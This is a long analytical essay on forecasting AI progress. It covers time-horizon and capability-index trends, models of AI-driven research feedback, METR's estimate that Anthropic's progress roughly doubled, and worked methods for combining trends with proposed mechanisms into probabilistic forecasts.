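This error was partly about what existing models could already do, not just how fast they were improving. Going from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20 takes 2.3 doublings, which is eight months of progress at the 2025 rate or 13 months at the rate Greenblatt had forecast. Someone who learns that AI is a year further along on one kind of task should move some forecast dates about a year earlier, but needs other evidence to conclude that the trend has become steeper. Greenblatt believes he has such evidence, because progress on these tasks seems to him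 faster than exponential.

Greenblatt's September argument has a mixed record. His forecast of steady progress failed on time horizons, the measure he cared most about, and he says reinforcement learning worked better than he had thought. The forecast did well on the ECI, which kept rising at almost exactly its earlier rate. The miss on time horizons doesn't show that better environments were the cause, since Greenblatt names several other factors, including better software around the models and tasks that suit repeated trial and error. His warning against double counting still holds, and he repeats it in the new essay, writing that more useful AI speeds up AI research but that his forecast already included this effect.

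Another prediction he made in the spring can be partly checked. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be a decent amount faster, partly because companies would train much larger models on general text. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was about five months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's own models. Wiblin thinks Anthropic trained Mythos from scratch, and repeats a rumour that it has about five times as many parameters as the previous generation. If Wiblin is right, training a larger model did produce a jump in capability, but Anthropic's models then went back to improving at about the old rate. He expects similar jumps every year or two, whenever companies have the chips for a new largest model. If so, these jumps are also part of the long-term trend, and a forecaster should count them as acceleration only if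 they become larger or more frequent.

### Predicted slowdowns

People who expected AI progress to slow down have also been wrong so far, and for a related reason. At the end of 2024, commentators were debating whether training bigger models on more data still helped. In *19th December 2024*, Willison (2024) says the new dominant narrative was that such scaling was dead. This was partly right, since the very large models of early 2025 disappointed many people. But the best ECI scores were already growing at the faster rate, because reasoning models had taken over as a source of gains.

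The next warning was that the rapid growth in computation used to train reasoning models would slow. OpenAI had reported using ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on its model o3 as on o1, its predecessor. In his May 2025 essay, Greenblatt guessed that companies had enough chips to increase this computation about 30-fold more, after which growth would be limited by how fast they could add chips. Epoch AI published a similar warning that month. OpenAI's first reasoning model and o3 came out seven months apart. If computation kept growing tenfold every seven months, a 30-fold increase would take about ten months and use up the spare chips around February 2026.

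In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and the ECI was still on its trend in June. Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to know whether they reached the limit. If they did, larger models and better ways of using them may have made up the difference. Greenblatt didn't say how large any slowdown would be, so his warning did not fail in the way a dated prediction can. But anyone who used it to forecast a slowdown by mid-2026 was wrong on both measures.

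Extending METR's older, slower trend, which includes the early GPT models, would also have underestimated progress. In the discussion of Greenblatt's September essay, a reader took that trend to predict a horizon of eight hours in March 2027. METR's estimates passed eight hours about a year before that date. The reader considered the forecast a slowdown because models since 2024 had been improving faster than the trend, but he still thought progress was more likely to slow by 2027 than to speed up.

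Early in 2026, some forecasters predicted that horizons would return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027, as reinforcement learning came to take up a large share of companies' computation. If horizons double every three and a half months for two years and then every seven, they end up about 11 times as long as on the old trend and stay two years ahead of it. What now looks like a change in slope would then have been a large jump in level. In July 2026 Wiblin still put the doubling time at four months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, but its predicted date has not passed either. The same is true of the later plateau that Ge and colleagues forecast from S-shaped curves.

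Ajeya Cotra moved in the opposite direction. She came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. At the start of 2026, she forecast that the longest horizon METR would report that year would be 24 hours. A few months later she expected 100 hours by the end of the year, according to daily.dev's *Import AI 448*. To go from 12 hours in February to 100 by December, the horizon would have to double about every three and a half months, much the same rate as in 2025.

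It may be impossible to score either forecast. METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models, and Wiblin says only that these models often complete work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. If METR doesn't add longer tasks, the year could end without a measurement that distinguishes 40 hours from 100. The ECI can still rank new models, so a forecast in index points is more likely to be settled.

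Anthropic's forecast is easier to judge, at least if it fails. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline now only months away. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt was sceptical, and in September 2025 he thought on-trend progress was very unlikely to lead to full automation of AI research within three years.

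## Is AI that automates AI research a different kind of mechanism?

The forecasts by Greenblatt and Anthropic both concern AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It differs from a better optimizer or a new set of training environments because its strength depends on the capability being forecast. An optimizer doesn't save more computation next year just because AI has improved, but an AI system that can do a fifth of a researcher's work may soon have a successor that can do half of it. A trend line fitted to years when AI did little of the research will understate that growth, so a forecaster can add something for it without double counting. A line fitted to the past year already includes whatever help AI gave during that year, so a forecaster can add only the effect of further growth in that help.

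People tend to conflate three claims: that progress has sped up, that AI caused the speed-up, and that the speed-up will compound, with each gain making the next come sooner. Progress can speed up for other reasons, such as a company making good hires. Even if AI is the cause, it might double the pace of research once and never raise it again.

### When feedback accelerates progress

A short equation shows what compounding requires. Let A be software efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply the value of a given amount of training computation. Let E be all the research effort that people and machines have put in so far, and suppose that

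A = E^r

The exponent r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency, while if r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the effort. If companies increase total effort at a steady rate by hiring people and buying chips, efficiency also grows at a steady rate, which is one way to get a straight trend.

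Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the amount of research it does each year is proportional to A. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the AI works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Result |
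|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | Feedback dies out |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | Constant rate |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | Acceleration |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the process first. If r is 0.5, efficiency still rises, but ever more slowly, even though AI is doing all the work. Full automation is therefore not enough for runaway progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, METR, July 2026) discusses a more detailed model of this feedback.

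The equation skips some steps in the loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Let a be the percentage by which labour grows when A grows by 1%, and b the percentage by which effort grows when labour grows by 1%. Progress accelerates only if a × b × r is greater than 1. In the table, a and b were both assumed to be 1.

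### Scarce chips and unautomated steps

In practice b is below 1, because researchers have to test their ideas and tests need chips. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, uses a simple rule in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Research effort is the square root of their product. Doubling both doubles the effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 41%, so b is one half.

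That can reverse the result. Suppose r is 1.5. If chips were not a limit, each doubling of efficiency would take 21% less time than the last. If b is one half, each doubling takes 12% more time than the last, and the feedback dies out. Progress accelerates again if AI labour grows fast enough to make up for the shortage of chips, for example if a is 2.

Steps that AI can't do yet also limit the gain. Suppose coding takes 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 6% + 40% = 46% as long, so it is 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. But if AI could speed up 90% of the work, the limit would rise to a tenfold speedup. Partial automation may therefore bring modest gains for a long time, followed by much larger ones as AI takes over the last slow steps.

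Because of these limits, a fourfold gain in staff output doesn't make progress four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was as happy with its models as it would be with no AI but technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

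Even if they were, four times the labour would produce twice the research effort under the square-root rule. Better methods would then arrive about twice as fast, but they account for only part of the growth in effective compute. The rest comes from bigger training runs, which more productive staff don't directly enlarge. The last column below assumes that better methods normally provide between half and two thirds of the growth.

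| Labour, compared with no AI | Research effort, chips fixed | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 to 2.3 times |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reverses this calculation. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires better methods to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

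She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by steadily hiring more people and buying more chips. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, while hiring continues at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace, and after several months of faster progress the necessary gain in labour may be around tenfold.

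### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

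METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

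Public scores up to July had looked more like a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview than a lasting change in the rate of progress. METR could also see newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump, but thinks the internal models rule that out. The case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

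In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version combined a substantial jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and it fit the points quite well. This would resemble 2024, when a level jump and a slope change seem to have happened together. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, and a slope 1.63 times the old one would rise by about 25, so both give forecasters nearly the same prediction. Dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and suspects that each pair shares an underlying model. If so, the two internal models add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

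METR's estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the 1.4 might understate Anthropic's real progress.

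The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest, so it may overstate progress on messier work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

Some people had already doubted the index after Mythos. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for the ones Epoch AI uses, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's. It mentions that the writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to put the Mythos score on a comparable scale. The check is sensible, but a language model's conversion between two indexes is weak evidence for or against the jump.

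So Anthropic has probably sped up, and a doubling is a reasonable best guess for well-defined tasks. The evidence that the whole industry has sped up is weaker, because METR studied only one company and Epoch AI's public record scores were still rising at about 15 points a year in June.

### Did AI cause it?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, rather than twice as fast.

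METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. This counts against a rival explanation that Forecasting AI Futures had considered plausible, in which Mythos stood out because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model, and progress would slow once computation returned to its trend.

Causes other than AI probably mattered more at the beginning. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain how long it has lasted. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that human research explained the gains in Mythos Preview. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

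METR wrote about a hundred pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid helping other developers speed up, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is best treated as the judgement of well-informed people with no financial stake in the answer.

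Most of the public evidence is self-reported. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. Cotra notes that the 12 is close to her estimate that labour must have grown about tenfold.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because her estimate assumes that labour and chips matter equally. The initial requirement of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5 if labour mattered twice as much as chips, and rise to between 8 and 27 if chips mattered twice as much as labour. METR calls the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

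People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. As IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* recounts, they took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

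Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 used a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) criticised this survey too. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence. It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. METR reported such a speed-up in November.

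Counts of code have a similar problem, though they seem more objective. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* admits that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under all the standard economic models he tried, coding tools alone would have more than doubled each researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with him.

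For example, if code has one third of the weight in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice, the output. According to the earlier table, doubling labour makes overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Thezvi says Greenblatt expected nearly the same speed-up for 2026, 1.15 to 1.3 times, which is well below what METR found a few months later.

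Anthropic has also tested its models on a small part of the research process by having each new one speed up the same training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody had audited these results, and Anthropic had just filed to go public. The test shows directly that AI can do useful research engineering on a task that is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how well AI can decide which experiment to run.

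Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates the index and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

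But the share of the work that AI does doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at the same speed as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. METR also heard that most of the present speed-up comes from AI assisting people rather than working on its own, so the index largely doesn't measure what is speeding up research now.

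A company could settle much of this by doing a random selection of its research projects without AI for a few months. This would be expensive, and the cost would rise as AI became more useful.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has to take a position on the first two claims, that progress has sped up and that AI caused it, because its safety policy contains a threshold based on them. As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version of the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the doubling is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

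Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely by the time it reaches this point. Its public position changed quickly over the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Research is significantly faster with AI, but not twice as fast |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
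| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Speed-up of 1.7 times |
| Early November | Amended share prospectus | May "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Has met it, judging by expected future models |

In the August report, Anthropic had already lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,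 research group says*.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that the last two rows of the table can both be true, though they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, and the prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

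Anthropic's determination adds little to METR's evidence because it is partly a forecast and Anthropic has incentives in both directions. Rapid progress may attract investors, but crossing the threshold brings safety duties and public alarm. The determination does show that Anthropic now takes a sustained doubling seriously enough to warn shareholders about it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is better evidence on whether AI has already doubled the pace.

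### Will it compound?

A doubling caused by AI would be a large slope change even if it went no further. Cotra argues that it could compound extremely rapidly, because better models would speed up researchers further, and they would then build still better models sooner. She writes that extrapolating this naively implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Her conclusion is conditional on the acceleration compounding, which the measurements so far don't establish.

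Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. His reasons correspond to the three exponents in the feedback condition.

He raised his estimate of a the most, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large increase in research labour. He changed his view of b only slightly. A twofold speed-up without more chips shows that a shortage of chips doesn't prevent all gains, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Some methods may also work only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Researchers can't discover or use those methods without more computation. He raised r a little, because some recent progress, such as in reinforcement learning, seems to have come from ideas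 being easier to find than he had expected.

Most of this depends on METR's claim that AI caused the speed-up. Davidson notes that someone who doubts the claim should raise their estimate of r by more, since something other than AI must then explain the faster progress. But if r is high only because reinforcement learning was new, it may fall again as researchers exhaust the easy gains.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, in data, or in computing power for training and experiments. METR isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

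*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from outside the large AI companies, measures experimental research taste, meaning how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. Better taste could ease the shortage of chips because a researcher who has it wastes fewer experiments. Doubling it is like being able to run experiments twice as fast on the same chips.

To separate taste from coding skill, they had each model describe experiments in words and had the same coding agent carry them out. The eight research tasks included selecting training text, and each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

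The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then. Under the square-root rule, a multiplier of 2.3 throughout a laboratory would raise research effort by about 50%.

Another measure from the same runs, the quality of the models' final results regardless of how long they took, doubled every 14.6 months with no break in the trend. The two measures can differ because progress on a task usually flattens out. Suppose one model matches the expert's 40-hour score after 10 hours and finishes 10% above it, and the next matches it after 5 hours and finishes 15% above it. The compute multiplier has doubled, from 4 to 8, but the final result is less than 5% better. The multiplier is the relevant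 measure if AI progress depends on reaching known levels with less compute, but final quality, which shows no acceleration, is more relevant if progress depends on results that experts could not reach at all.

The break may be exaggerated. Any attempt that scores below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier on that task, however bad it is, which could make early progress look flatter than it was. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this problem by also comparing models with GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5, but they warn that the choice of tasks, budgets and baselines can change the doubling time. Their tasks also have quick feedback and are easy to check.

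Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model's probability that better taste alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that skill on their eight tasks carries over to research at the leading companies and that the trend in ten months of data will continue.

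Better AI also creates feedback by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. This can make the total grow faster each year even if neither company's growth rate rises. For example, if one company grows fourfold every year from $10 billion and another grows tenfold every year from $1 billion, their combined revenue grows 4.5-fold in the first year, 5.2-fold in the second and 6.3-fold in the third. A forecaster who sees an industry total speed up should check whether each company's growth has sped up before concluding that feedback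 is responsible.

The one change in METR's index from 15 points a year to 29 can't show that acceleration compounds, because a single lasting boost from AI would produce the same two rates. Compounding requires the new rate to rise as well. If Anthropic's rate stays at 29 points a year after October 2026, its models will gain about 15 points in six months. If the rate grows steadily and doubles within a year, they will gain about 17. That difference is too small to detect when a single model's score is uncertain by several points. After a full year the gains would be 29 and 42 points, a difference large enough to detect if Anthropic or METR keeps publishing results for unreleased models.

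## How should a trend and a proposed mechanism be combined in one forecast?

Finding out whether AI-driven research compounds will take a year or more, and people need forecasts of next year's models before then. A forecaster can start from the trend and adjust it for a proposed mechanism in six steps.

Suppose an index like the ECI has been gaining 15 points a year, and researchers say a new way of generating training data will add 10 points over the coming year. These numbers, and those in the examples that build on this one, are invented.

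1. Fix the metric, the baseline window and the date. Here the question is how much the record score will rise in twelve months, and the baseline is the last two years. It helps to choose a metric on which people know what level matters. AI Futures Project now bases some of its forecasts on how much AI speeds up coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the value at which AI could take over coding is much less uncertain on this measure than on time horizons.

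2. State the claim in months of trend progress. Ten points on a line of 15 a year is eight months. The forecaster also writes down whether the gain comes once or every year. In this case it comes once.

3. Estimate the chance that the method works in time. This is really two estimates. If the method has a 60% chance of working in a full-sized model, and a 50% chance of reaching a finished model within the year if it does, the chance is 30% and the expected gain is 3 points. The delay can be long. A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay pointed out that Anthropic took about a year and a half to match OpenAI's chatbots and Google more than two years, though the idea was clearly worth copying. For a forecast of the record score, only the fastest company's delay matters.

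4. Remove what the trend already contains. Suppose a typical year in the baseline began with candidates worth 2 points, estimated in the same way. Then only 1 of the 3 points is new.

5. Subtract displaced work. If half of the gain replaces progress that the same people and chips would have made elsewhere, 0.5 points remain. That is 12 days of progress.

6. Write the result as a mixture of scenarios, each with a probability. If the method fails, the index gains 14 points, because the 15-point trend includes 1 point from the usual candidates after displacement. If it works, it adds half of 10 points, and the index gains 19. The average is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 19, or 15.5 points.

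The forecast lead over the trend has shrunk from eight months to 12 days, though the forecaster never assumed that the method was bad. A 30% chance is generous compared with the record of published ideas. At 5%, the same steps give 14.25 points, which is 18 days behind the trend, because a year with only this candidate is worse than a typical one. If other candidates worth 2 points are also available this year, they belong on the list too, and the original forecast rises from 15.5 to 16.5 points.

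### When the average is an unlikely result

Suppose instead that the proposal is a new model design with a 20% chance of working in time. If it works, it adds 30 points, or two years of progress, so the expected gain is 6 points. The forecaster again removes 2 points for the usual candidates, but the design displaces no other work. The average forecast therefore rises by 4 points to 19, about three months ahead of the trend.

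However, the index gains 13 points if the design fails and 43 if it works. A forecaster who reports only the average, 19 points, predicts a gain that probably won't happen in either case.

The standard way to combine such scenarios is a linear pool, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace back at least to 1961. It multiplies each scenario's whole probability distribution by the scenario's weight and adds the results. If scenario i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the combined mean is μ = Σwᵢμᵢ, and the combined variance is

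σ² = Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the ordinary uncertainty within the scenarios, and the second is the uncertainty from differences between them. The table assumes that results within each scenario follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| | Data method | New design |
|---|---|---|
| If it fails | 70% chance, 14 points | 80% chance, 13 points |
| If it works | 30% chance, 19 points | 20% chance, 43 points |
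| Mean | 15.5 | 19 |
| Median | 15.3 | 14 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Chance of landing within 3 points of the mean | 56% | 13% |

A mean and a range describe the data method's forecast well enough because its two scenarios overlap, but they would be badly misleading for the new design. The new design has about a 1% chance of gaining between 20 and 36 points, but under a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, that chance would be 38%. The new design's median is also below the old trend while its mean is well above it, so its forecast could correctly be described as either slower or faster than trend.

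Some researchers prefer to average forecasts quantile by quantile, combining the two medians, the two 90th percentiles, and so on. Wang and colleagues cite evidence for this method when several experts estimate the same quantity. For the new design, it would produce a narrow curve centred on 19 points, with a 68% chance of a result within 3 points of that figure, compared with 13% in the mixture. Averaging quantiles makes sense if the truth may lie between the two estimates, but a design that either works or fails is unlikely to produce a result between them.

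The weights in this mixture come from the third step. A forecaster also needs weights to combine two people's rival forecasts, for example one from the trend and one from a detailed model of AI research. Wang and colleagues found across decades of studies that a simple average of forecasts is surprisingly hard to beat. In a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) still treats equal weights as the standard benchmark. The usual explanation is that estimating better weights from a short record adds more error than it removes, and the record in AI is very short.

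Averaging helps less when the forecasts rely on the same information. AI Futures Project combines three methods for predicting when AI will be able to take over coding, with weights that each author chooses. The methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had built the methods from different data.

### Which numbers deserve the most work

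The next table shows how the mean forecast changes when a forecaster halves or doubles only one input. The figures are points above or below the 15-point trend. Before any change, the mean forecast is +0.5 for the data method and +4 for the new design.

| Input | Data method: halved, doubled | New design: halved, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working in time | −0.25, +2 | +1, +10 |
| Size of the gain | −0.25, +2 | +1, +10 |
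| Value of the usual candidates | +1, −0.5 | +5, +2 |
| Share left after displacement | +0.25, +1 | +2, already at 100% |

Doubling a mechanism's chance of success raises the mean forecast as much as doubling the size of its gain, because the forecaster multiplies the two. The scenarios differ, though. Doubling the chance gives a 40% probability of gaining 43 points, while doubling the size gives a 20% probability of gaining 73. Estimating the chance usually deserves more work, because small trials give some idea of how large a gain might be, but informed people could easily put the chance anywhere from 5% to 60%.

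Optimism does less damage if it affects the past estimates too. If a forecaster doubles every probability, both for today's method and for the old candidates, the adjustment for the data method rises from 0.5 points to 1. It would rise to 2 if only the probabilities for today's method were doubled. This is a good reason to have the same person judge both lists, preferably without knowing which of the old ideas worked.

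For the data method, though, the slope of the trend matters more than all of this. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on the scale they used, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. With the same proportional uncertainty, a trend of 15 points a year would have a range of about 12 to 18. An error of 3 points in the baseline is six times as large as the adjustment of 0.5, so a forecaster with limited time should probably use it to check the baseline.

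### Planning for the 20%

The mean is the right summary when costs or benefits rise in proportion to the score, but not when something important happens at a particular score. Suppose a company will need a new safeguard once models have gained another 30 points. That gain would take two years on the old trend and 19 months at the mean rate of 19 points a year. A planner who uses either figure will conclude that the safeguard won't be needed this year, but the mixture gives a 20% chance that it will be.

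If the safeguard costs $2 million and lacking it would cost $50 million, building it now is worthwhile as long as the new design has more than a 4% chance of success. The planner can therefore prepare for the design's success while thinking it will probably fail. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt similarly cites the chance of a massive breakthrough as one reason not to give full automation of AI research within a few years a very low probability.

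*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, recommends using AI forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report also gives a good reason not to take this too far, which is that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe with a small probability. Money spent on one unlikely scenario isn't available for others. The report therefore recommends prioritizing measures that are useful in many scenarios, such as the ability to test new models, and stating explicitly which other measures depend on a fast timeline.

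The 4% threshold is also only as accurate as the two cost figures. Someone who can't estimate the loss to within a factor of ten can't be sure whether a 20% chance is enough.

### Brakes get the same six steps

A forecaster who looks only for reasons to expect faster progress will tend to forecast above the trend, even if every reason is sound. Forecasters who include such reasons should therefore look equally hard for reasons to expect slower progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. AI Futures Project, by contrast, gives timelines conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible. Conditional timelines are reasonable, but a forecast of what will happen also needs a probability that developers will go slower.

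Ho and colleagues say their extrapolation could be too high if growth in computing power slows, and their estimates give a rough idea of the effect. With training computation held fixed, better methods alone would raise their measure by about 0.3 units a year out of 0.55. On the 15-point index, methods would then contribute about 8 points a year and growing computation about 7. If computation grew half as fast, the index would lose about 3.5 points a year. The estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the true loss could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. The calculation also leaves out the effect of experiments that researchers couldn't run for lack of computing power.

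Existing methods can also run out of easy gains, as some people expected of reinforcement learning. And companies may pause training, by choice or because a government requires it. A three-month pause by every leading company would reduce the index's gain by up to 3.75 points. If only one company paused, its competitors could still set records, so the effect on the index might be close to zero.

| Possible brake | Chance this year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
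|---|---|---|---|
| Computation grows half as fast | 20% | 3.5 points | 0.7 |
| Current methods yield much less | 20% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| All leading companies pause for three months | 10% | 3.75 points | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.1 |

Double counting is as much of a risk with obstacles as with accelerators. Companies were short of chips and old methods were losing their value throughout the baseline period, so the trend already includes some drag. If the usual drag is worth 1 point, 1.1 points of extra loss are left. People also respond to obstacles, for example by working on efficiency when chips are scarce or by continuing to develop methods during a pause. If this offsets half the extra loss, about 0.5 points remain, which cancels the gain from the data method and returns the forecast to 15 points.

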